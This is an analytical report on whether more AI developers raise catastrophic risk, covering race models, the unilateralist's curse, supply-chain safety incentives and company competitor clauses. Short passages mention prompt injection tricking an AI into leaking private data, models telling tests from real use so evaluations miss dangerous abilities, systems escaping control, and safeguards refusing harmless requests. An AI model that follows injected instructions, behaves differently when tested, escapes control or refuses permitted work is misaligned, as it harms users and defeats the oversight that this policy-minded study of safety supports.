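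All of this depends on delay being useful. If safety research made no progress during the delay, going slower would only prolong everyone's exposure to systems that were already dangerous. Then a lone developer would not slow down, and a common rule would not require developers to. The tiny research share in the first row also depends on Gan's generous assumption that computing power doubles every six months throughout. Under that assumption, a developer that uses 0.06% of its computing power for research still finishes in under six years.

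### Competition for the prize, or the number of developers?

The three developers are faster than a lone one because they compete for a prize and because each counts only the part of the hazard that falls on itself. Gan separates these two effects by removing each in turn.

The contest for the prize and each developer's neglect of shared harm both raise the risk. With three developers, awarding the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer helped, would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, close to the 6% of a lone developer. Keeping the contest but making each developer count its own hazard in full would cut it to 33%. The two causes multiply each other, because a developer that bears a third of the danger it creates is three times as willing to accept danger for a better chance of the prize. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest explains 65% of the gap between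 the race and the common rule. In the lower-danger case it explains 44%, so the neglect of shared harm matters more there.

Three developers with nothing to win from one another would therefore be only a little more dangerous than one. Gan finds that developers would also be in that position if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In his main results, the number of companies matters mainly because each one is a rival.

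That conclusion depends on an assumption in the main version of the model that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. Each of three developers accounts for a third of the hazard, and each of six for a sixth. Gan adopts this rule to isolate the change in incentives, but it is an odd description of an industry, since one company's model doesn't become less likely to escape control because another company has started up.

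His alternative gives each developer its own hazard, which is the same for all of them and doesn't depend on how many there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four, 7.5% for five and 5.4% for ten. With each developer added after the third, every developer has slightly less reason to hurry. In a crowded field a developer is unlikely to win whatever it does, so a month's head start adds little to its chances, and most of what it can expect is the value it keeps even if it loses.

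Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Comparing two developers with five shows why. The hurdle is the same in both cases, so each developer works at the same speed and is no less careful when there are five. Five developers therefore produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. If the probability of catastrophe were 50% with two developers, it would be 82% with five.

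The fourth premise therefore combines two claims, that more rivals make each developer less safe and that more developers make the world less safe. In this version of the model, adding developers beyond the third no longer makes each one less safe, but it still makes the world less safe.

What each paper holds fixed explains most of the difference between their results.

| Model | What happens when a developer joins | Care taken by each developer | Total risk |
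|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its capability comes from the same range as everyone else's; only the winner's precautions matter | Usually falls, because the top two are closer together | Usually rises, by less each time |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's resources stay the same, so every firm gets smaller | Falls | Rises |
| Gan, main version | Every developer keeps its own computing power; total hazard at a given speed stays the same | Falls until research reaches its ceiling | Rises, then levels off |
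| Gan, alternative version | Every developer keeps its own computing power and its own hazard | Falls up to three developers, then recovers slightly | Rises from one developer to five |

A start-up that hires staff from existing laboratories and outbids them for scarce chips resembles the newcomer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. One that brings new funding and builds its own data centres is closer to the newcomer in Gan's model. Most real entrants do some of both.

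Gan's comparison includes only equally capable developers, so it leaves out the size of the leader's lead. A new company two years behind the leader would put far less pressure on it than his fourth developer does. His results apply best to newcomers that catch up with the leader, and counting every company that trains large models would overstate the danger from rivalry.

### Language models in larger races

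*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment to races between three, four or five companies, with language models making the decisions. As before, Unsafe was faster than Safe but could make the winner lose everything.

Two small OpenAI models played the larger races, 180 in all.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
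|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, share of Unsafe choices | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, share of Unsafe choices | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Both models chose Unsafe most often with four companies, but neither chose it steadily more often as the number of companies grew. The difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes.

As the number of companies rises from one column to the next, the payoffs change and the written instructions get longer. In each round, the companies share an income of 4 units in proportion to their speed, and choosing Safe costs a company 1 unit. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns a third of a unit when there are three, earns nothing when there are four, and loses a fifth of a unit when there are five. The amount a company gives up by choosing Safe when all the others do also shrinks slightly, from 1.38 units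 with three companies to 1.29 with five. A change in the models' choices could be a response to these payoffs rather than to the number of rivals. Pham and colleagues conclude that they can't isolate the effect of group size, and they ran no matching two-company races for comparison.

Small changes to the instructions also had much larger effects than the number of competitors. In a separate part of the study, the researchers told the models how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. Changing the number of competitors never shifted either model's share by more than 11 points.

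It is also unclear whether the models could follow the game. The detailed test of this was on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model with these error rates can make a series of choices that looks sensible without weighing the risks.

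Even with perfect understanding, these results would be weak evidence about AI companies, because the game leaves out harm to bystanders, regulators, talks between competitors and uncertainty about how capable anyone is. The study is useful mainly as a warning against treating simulated races as evidence of whether an extra company makes the others reckless.

### Mistakes without a race

More developers can add risk even if they don't compete. Suppose several organisations have each built the same dangerous system, and all want only what is best for the world. Each tests its system and decides whether releasing it would do more good than harm. The tests are imperfect, so each organisation might approve a harmful release by mistake, and one mistake is enough for the system to get out. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's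 Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

If each developer wrongly clears a dangerous release 5% of the time, the chance that three developers all decide correctly is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the chance that at least one releases is 14%. With ten developers it is 40%, and with thirty it is 79%. Unlike the effect of rivalry, this effect doesn't fade after the first few competitors. Each new developer adds less risk than the one before, with the tenth adding 3 percentage points, but the total keeps rising towards 100%.

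This calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, but they probably aren't. Companies use many of the same published tests, hire from one another and build similar systems, so a danger that gets past one company's tests may well get past the others'. In the extreme case where they all always make the same mistake, the chance of a wrongful release is 5% whether there is one developer or thirty.

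In intermediate cases, the risk depends on how the mistakes are related. The table compares independent mistakes with two other possibilities. In both, each developer still goes wrong 5% of the time.

| Developers | Independent mistakes | 3% of dangerous systems fool everyone; other mistakes are independent | One dangerous system in ten is hard to judge; each developer misjudges half of those and no others |
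|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% | 10% |

With three developers, the two kinds of shared difficulty produce almost the same risk, but with thirty, one produces 48% and the other 10%. In the last column, the risk barely rises after four or five developers, because by then at least one is almost certain to misjudge any hard case, and none ever misjudges an easy one. The 79% figure is an upper bound for equally careful developers whose mistakes have something in common, and the true number could be far lower. Arguing that extra developers add no risk is much harder, since they would all have to fail on exactly the same systems.

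Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose ten developers have an average error rate of 5%, but nine of them have a rate of 2% and the tenth has a rate of 32%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful release is 43%, slightly higher than if all ten had a rate of 5%. Removing one of the careful developers lowers that chance only to 42%, while removing the careless one lowers it to 17%. A policy that only reduced the number of developers would miss most of that benefit unless it happened to remove the careless one.

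Only developers that have a dangerous system can release one, so how many could do so again depends on how far ahead the leaders are. In Epoch AI's June figures, two companies were close to the top score, and nine, including those two, were within a year's progress of it. If a danger appeared at the frontier and a defence was ready within weeks, perhaps two companies would have to decide whether to release a dangerous system before then. If each had an independent 5% chance of releasing one by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10%. If the defence took a year, all nine might face that decision, and the chance would be 37%.

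The curse also depends on the number of decisions, which isn't the same as the number of companies. One developer that makes ten separate decisions about dangerous systems, with a 5% chance of error each time, runs the same 40% risk as ten developers that make one each. Three companies that release a new model every few weeks could make more of these decisions than ten slower ones. Concentration reduces this risk only if the remaining developers don't release enough extra models to make up the difference.

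Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. If a developer about to release a system learns that nine equally competent organisations have examined the same system and held it back, it has good evidence that its own tests missed something. Developers can follow this proposal without merging or limiting how many of them there are, but they have to know about one another's refusals, and companies rarely announce a model they have decided not to release.

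Competition can also add to the risk. A company may see its rivals' restraint as a market opportunity, and it may test less, which raises its error rate. If rivalry doubled the error rate to 10%, three developers would run a 27% risk and ten would run a 65% risk, again assuming independent mistakes. Ten developers that kept their error rate at 5% would still run a 40% risk, more than three whose rate had doubled. Good intentions and freedom from commercial pressure would therefore lower the risk in a large field, but not to the level of a small one.

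A single mistake matters more when the developer can't undo it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it once the danger becomes clear, although some harm may already have happened. A developer that has released open weights can't recall the copies, so one wrong release can leave a dangerous model in circulation even if nine other developers decide correctly.

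## When competition raises safety instead

In the race models discussed so far, safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage and wins it no customers. In many ordinary markets, though, customers reward safety. Parents pay more for a safer child seat, and diners who get food poisoning at one restaurant switch to another. If AI companies also competed on safety, an additional rival could make all of them more careful.

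Rivals compete on safety when the harm falls on the buyer and the buyer can judge safety before buying. The first condition isn't met when a pizza shop's riders run red lights, because they endanger other people on the road while the customer gets a hot pizza sooner. A dirty kitchen does hurt the customer, but the customer can't see it when ordering. Some towns inspect kitchens and make restaurants display the results, so customers can choose a clean restaurant.

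### Which AI harms buyers can avoid

| Harm | Does it fall on the buyer? | Can the buyer judge the risk before buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | Mostly, though a company's own customers may suffer too | Partly: a trial shows common errors but misses rare ones |
| Data leaks | Partly: the buyer loses secrets, and so do the people whose data it holds | Partly: security audits help but can't rule out a leak |
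| Catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon | No: most victims are strangers | No |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Only as a member of the public, whichever model the buyer chose | No |

A company that tries two models on a thousand of its own past questions will notice if one is wrong 5% of the time and the other 2%, since it will find about fifty mistakes with the first and twenty with the second. But no trial can show whether a model has a 1% or a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster. Either model would probably run for twenty years without one, and companies replace their models within months.

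Loss of control over an AI system could hurt buyers as badly as anyone else. But buying from the most careful developer doesn't protect a buyer from the least careful one, so buyers have little selfish reason to pay extra for safety.

Competition may even weaken protections against misuse. Safeguards sometimes refuse harmless requests, which annoys honest customers, and would-be attackers want a model without safeguards. Delaying a release as a precaution also inconveniences customers. When Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to people who defend computer systems, its other customers had to wait, even though the delay mostly protected other people.

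### Safety in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies the everyday harms near the top of the table and leaves out catastrophic risks. It models a market in which one *upstream* provider trains a language model and sells access to several competing *downstream* firms, which build it into their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, the agency suffers a damaged reputation or a fine, and the provider doesn't.

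The companies make their decisions in order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm negotiates its own access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Extra training makes accidents rarer, though each batch of data helps less than the one before. Every firm benefits from the provider's training, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

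The downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Tsoy's formulas give the ratio between what the agency gains and what the whole industry gains:

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

Here *m* is the number of firms, and *γ* (gamma) measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three firms and a *γ* of 0.5, the ratio is about 1.67. For every £1 the industry gains, the agency gains £1.67 and its two rivals lose 67p between them. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each firm has 29% more safety data than would maximise the firms' joint profit.

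That may still not be enough. Tsoy also calculates the level that would maximise the sum of the industry's profit and its customers' benefit from the products. In the same example, the firms fall 9% short of that level, and they would exceed it only if there were at least eight of them. This benchmark doesn't count the direct harm accidents do to customers.

More competitors can also reduce safety here. By the same formulas, going from two firms to five cuts each firm's safety data by about 17%, as long as the firms do some of the training themselves. In a more crowded market each firm sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents. With enough firms the effect reverses, because the provider can earn a fee from so many customers that doing all the safety training itself becomes profitable.

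The provider may invest too little because it collects only part of what its work is worth. Suppose better safety training would cost 20 and be worth 10 to each of three firms, for a total benefit of 30. If the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the provider gets half of that benefit, or 15, and loses 5. The firms would be better off covering that loss together, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already spent the money. If the provider charges by the amount of text processed, firms use the model less and the provider recovers even less, so it invests more under a flat subscription.

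The provider may not underinvest in safety, because rivalry also makes each downstream firm value safety at more than it is worth to the industry as a whole, and the provider can charge for that extra value. If downstream competition is fierce enough, this can outweigh the share of safety's value that the provider fails to capture.

Tsoy's analysis of regulation assumes that the authorities can enforce every rule perfectly.

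| Intervention | Effect on total safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for downstream products | Rises if the minimum is above what firms already do | Firms may give up on AI if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety level for the provider's model, checked by audit | Rises only if the provider's training alone then exceeds the level firms wanted | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
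| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidy to downstream firms | Rises while firms do some of the training | Costs public money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises once the provider does all of the training | Costs public money |

The audit has a limited effect because firms cut their own training when the provider does more. If they want a total of 100 units and the provider supplies 40, they add 60. If the audit makes the provider supply 70, they add only 30, and the total stays at 100. The total rises only if the audit requires more than 100 units from the provider. The change could still save money, since one company would do work that several had been repeating.

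Making the provider pay for accidents improves safety only in some cases. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody changes their safety work. A new liability raises investment when further training can prevent the accidents. When it can't, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

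Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. If switching between them is costly for firms, competition lowers the providers' fees but doesn't change safety investment. The number of frontier developers would then make little difference to everyday reliability. However, the sketch doesn't include a race to release first, so it doesn't show whether providers in a hurry would skip safety training. A firm that used an open-weight model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider would add to it on the firm's behalf.

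In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which models quality in general rather than safety specifically, policies that make downstream firms compete harder on price also weaken their incentive to improve their products. The AI provider responds by charging them less to adapt its model, which restores some of that incentive.

### What happened in other industries

New York State lets private garages test cars for excess pollution. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages have to attract drivers in other ways. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles.

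Each extra competitor raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth. Armstrong and colleagues' race model follows the same general pattern.

Several comparisons suggest that the garages were cheating to keep customers. Competition raised the pass rate for cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. New garages reacted about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones did. Garages also had a motive to be lenient, since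 drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

Here drivers could easily judge the service, but the harm fell on everyone who breathed the air. Competition led testers to give drivers the passes they wanted.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that vehicle inspectors in Chile started to misreport results as soon as a market had competition. Giving each market to a single inspection company lowered approval rates and cut emissions permanently, without making the service worse. Companies could still compete beforehand for the right to run a market. A similar arrangement for AI would mean licensing a single developer, but regulators have no test for a frontier model as reliable as the one they can use to check a garage.

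Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare the ratings that the two older agencies gave under more and less competition.

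Their ratings became more generous. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five got a rating one step better. Allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes in their finances reduced the figure to one in nine and weakened the statistical evidence. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies in the risky half of the scale were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the safe half. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

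Neither condition held. The borrowing company pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors lose money if it is wrong and have to wait years to find out whether it was accurate. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with Hong and Kacperczyk's research on stock analysts, which found that competition had good effects. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts are short-term, so mistakes show up sooner.

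Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, and that competition shrinks those later profits. Similarly, an AI developer that expects years of high earnings might have more to lose from a scandal than one struggling to survive. The credit evidence is open to dispute because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways, though Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with those possible differences in mind. Becker and Milbourn also cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered that market.

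English hospitals came closer to meeting both conditions. In 2006 the government began to let patients choose where to have treatment and gave them information about quality and waiting times. It also set prices centrally, so hospitals had to compete for patients on something other than price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used records from 162 hospitals to compare how results changed in places with more and less room for competition. Where patients had more hospitals they could realistically choose from, they became less likely to die and had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

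An earlier reform of the same health service had the opposite result. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper studied deaths after heart attacks during the 1990s and found that more competition appeared to go with worse care. Before 2006, local public agencies chose hospitals for their patients and bargained over the price, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* describes. A hospital could win their business by charging less, even if patients suffered. The health service also changed in other ways between the two periods, so the contrast doesn't prove that fixed prices and better information caused the different results.

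Fixed prices can't fully explain why competition sometimes raises safety, because New York also fixed the price of its emissions tests. When prices are fixed, sellers compete on whatever else their customers can see and value. That includes survival for patients, but drivers whose cars might fail an emissions test want a lenient mechanic.

Airline passengers bear the harm of a crash but can't judge the risk, because crashes are so rare that passengers learn almost nothing from an airline's recent record. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest among smaller airlines. Because the study measured profits rather than competition, it is only indirect evidence that rivalry could reduce safety by leaving airlines short of money, even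 though their customers care a great deal about safety.

Later research found a more complicated link between profit and safety. Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The riskiest airlines were therefore those close to their profit goals, where a small saving could decide whether they met them.

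### Whether AI companies are racing to the top

Anthropic describes its strategy as a race to the top, in which it adopts careful practices and hopes to push other developers to match them. The pressure could come from customers, from employees who prefer to work for a careful company, or from officials who ask other developers why they are doing less. Rivals' behaviour since 2023 offers some evidence of this effect, but it is hard to tell whether they copied a practice, followed an official request or developed it independently.

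The safety practice that has spread the furthest is publishing a plan for managing the risks of future models. Anthropic released one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before any law required it. Later that May, sixteen companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish such plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published plans or drafts that month. One company may well have influenced another to publish the early plans, but the timing of the later ones suggests that companies published them to meet the deadline.

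Regulation has since made the two explanations harder to separate. European Union obligations for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, and California has required large frontier developers to publish their plans since January 2026. A company that adopts the practice now may simply be obeying the law. A published plan also commits a company to less than it seems to if it includes a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable system without them.

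Protection against biological weapons is a better test, because it burdens developers and gives ordinary customers almost no benefit. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, saying it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, though no American law required either company to do so.

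Even so, OpenAI may not have been copying. Its plan had included a threshold for biological risk since 2023, and its models were improving at about the same time as Anthropic's. The European duties were also only weeks away. If Anthropic's example mattered, it probably influenced OpenAI through its staff, its reputation or the expectation of regulation, since few customers choose a chatbot because it refuses to help with weapons.

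Competition for customers is more likely to improve protection against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to trick an AI system that reads it, for example into revealing a company's private data. The buyer bears much of the harm and can test how well a system resists these attacks before signing a contract. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. This suggests that Anthropic thought this kind of safety would help it win customers, though it was the company's claim about its own product and doesn't show that rivals improved theirs in response.

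## How company safety rules hold or give way

In a *frontier safety policy*, a developer names dangerous abilities that its future models might have and promises specific protections for any model that has them. Most plans companies have published since 2023 follow this pattern, which Anthropic (2026) describes as if-then commitments.

A *capability threshold* is a description of a dangerous ability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for a model with this ability include software that screens conversations for weapons content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around that software, and security against theft of the model's weights. Some policies also commit the developer to stop if the safeguards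 aren't ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 because tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards.

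Many cases are less clear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the studies finish. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

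*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with a safety policy in October 2025. They included all five American companies in the earlier table of nine leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) but none of the four Chinese companies. The only Chinese organisation on the list was the Shanghai AI Lab. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counted twelve in early 2026, perhaps because it included only companies and the Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute.

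### Competitor clauses

At least six of the thirteen organisations take account of what other developers' models can already do. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected the wording.

| Company and date of policy | What it compares | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Its safeguards with those of a rival that has passed a threshold, or soon will | It may lower its safeguards if the rival lacks equivalent ones |
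| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its safeguards with those of a rival whose system has High or Critical capability | It may adjust its safeguards if the rival lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model with publicly available models that have weaker security | It may lower security if its model is not meaningfully more capable |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world with and without its model | A model passes the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not happen without it |
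| Microsoft, February 2025 | Its model with available tools, including open-weight models | The extra ability counts towards its risk assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Its model with public research and existing tools | Only substantial extra help counts towards its thresholds |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most explicit clauses about rival models. Microsoft and Amazon say much less, and may give those models only a little weight in their decisions.

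OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them, but OpenAI attached several conditions when it introduced the clause. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to show that it is. OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its own safeguards can do less good after such a release.

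Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it loosen its own restrictions. In 2023 it could do so only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if even one rival lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and it promised to press the American government to regulate.

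Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still says that its security recommendations will do little good unless the whole field follows them.

None of the policies mentions the disadvantage of being more careful than a competitor, though Williams and colleagues think this may be part of the motive. They also point out that the clauses are unusual. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they do so to set a minimum standard, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. A competitor's worse safety record would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let an airline do fewer safety checks.

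### Why matching a careless rival can add risk

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A rival may also exaggerate what its model can do and keep some of its safeguards secret. Either would make relaxing safeguards look safer than it is, and a company under commercial pressure has little reason to check for such errors.

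Even a company with perfect information about its rival could add to the total risk. How much it adds depends on the kind of harm.

Accidents increase with the number of users. Suppose two companies each have a chatbot with 100 million users, and bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million each year without safeguards and one in ten million with them. If only one company drops its safeguards, 110 people are seriously harmed each year. If the other company drops its safeguards too because "the risk already exists", the total rises to 200.

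The risk of losing control is similar, because each extra unguarded system is another that might escape. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous.

The argument for relaxing safeguards when a competitor's model has none works best for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to build a weapon may need only one unguarded model. Even then, it holds only if that person knows which model is unguarded, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using two models together. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Forty start with an unguarded model, and the other 60 with a more famous one that refuses them. If half of those 60 switch, 70 people get help. If the famous model's developer then drops its safeguards, all 100 get help.

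Open-weight models could make these clauses easy to trigger, because users can remove the models' safeguards. If dangerous abilities reach open models as quickly as general ability did in 2026, a developer could point to an equivalent model without safeguards about four months after its own model crossed a threshold. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights from theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

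Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from using the clauses. A company that recognises a danger, protects against it and then removes the protection will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. It may also be unable to escape liability by arguing that its rivals would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

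### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways these clauses could weaken safety standards. One is sudden, where a company abandons a safeguard and its rivals quickly do the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot, and his reasoning applies easily to companies.

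Suppose each of five companies has a *tipping point*, the number of other companies that must relax their safety rules before it relaxes its own. Their tipping points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

1. The company with a tipping point of 0 relaxes without any prompting.
2. One company has now relaxed, which is enough for the company with a tipping point of 1.
3. Two have relaxed, so the company with a tipping point of 2 follows.
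4. The last two companies follow in the same way, and all five have relaxed.

If one number changes, so that the tipping points are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the first company still relaxes its safeguards. Every other company is waiting for at least two to do so, so the remaining four keep theirs. An observer might conclude that this industry was far more responsible than the other, although they differ only in that one company had a slightly higher tipping point.

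Adding or removing a company can have either effect.

| Tipping points | Number of companies | How many relax |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 1 |

If the most patient of the original five companies is removed, the other four still relax their rules. If the company with a tipping point of 1 is removed instead, only the first company relaxes. The spread of tipping points can therefore matter more than the number of companies. The number still affects whether a cascade starts because, as with mistaken releases, each extra company is another that might relax first.

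Read literally, OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its safety rules once a single rival is careless, as Anthropic's clause did until February 2026. If four companies had such a clause and a fifth relaxed its rules unprompted, all four could follow at once. Requiring two careless rivals would prevent this and would be an easy change to a policy, but it would fail if two companies relaxed on their own.

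The example is harsher than the clauses, which permit a company to relax its safeguards but don't require it to. OpenAI has also promised to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. That promise limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the limit depends on how protective the least careful company is.

Safety rules can erode gradually even if no single company abandons them. If five companies take turns relaxing their rules, and each step raises the total risk by 5%, which everyone considers small, the total is 28% higher after one round and more than doubles after three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this "risk creep". Companies would notice it sooner if they compared every model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, because the risk of a baseline made up of rivals' latest models rises with each step.

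### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned for future models, including security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company said it couldn't commit to those measures on its own.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is the same one that makes stopping alone unattractive in the race models. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*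 reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic also said that ambiguous test results had weakened its case for government action, and that governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Some safeguards, it added, may be impossible for a single company to put in place alone. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, describe a level of security meant to stop the world's most capable hackers and consider it impossible at present. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

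Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded safety commitments from any AI company were worthless.

Williams and Freund were less harsh, though they had disliked the change at first. The old promise had never been absolute, because a footnote contained the competitor clause, and they doubted that Anthropic would really have paused. They preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But a company that publishes a report admitting high risk and then carries on probably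 attracts less attention from journalists and regulators than one that breaks a public promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding such reports.

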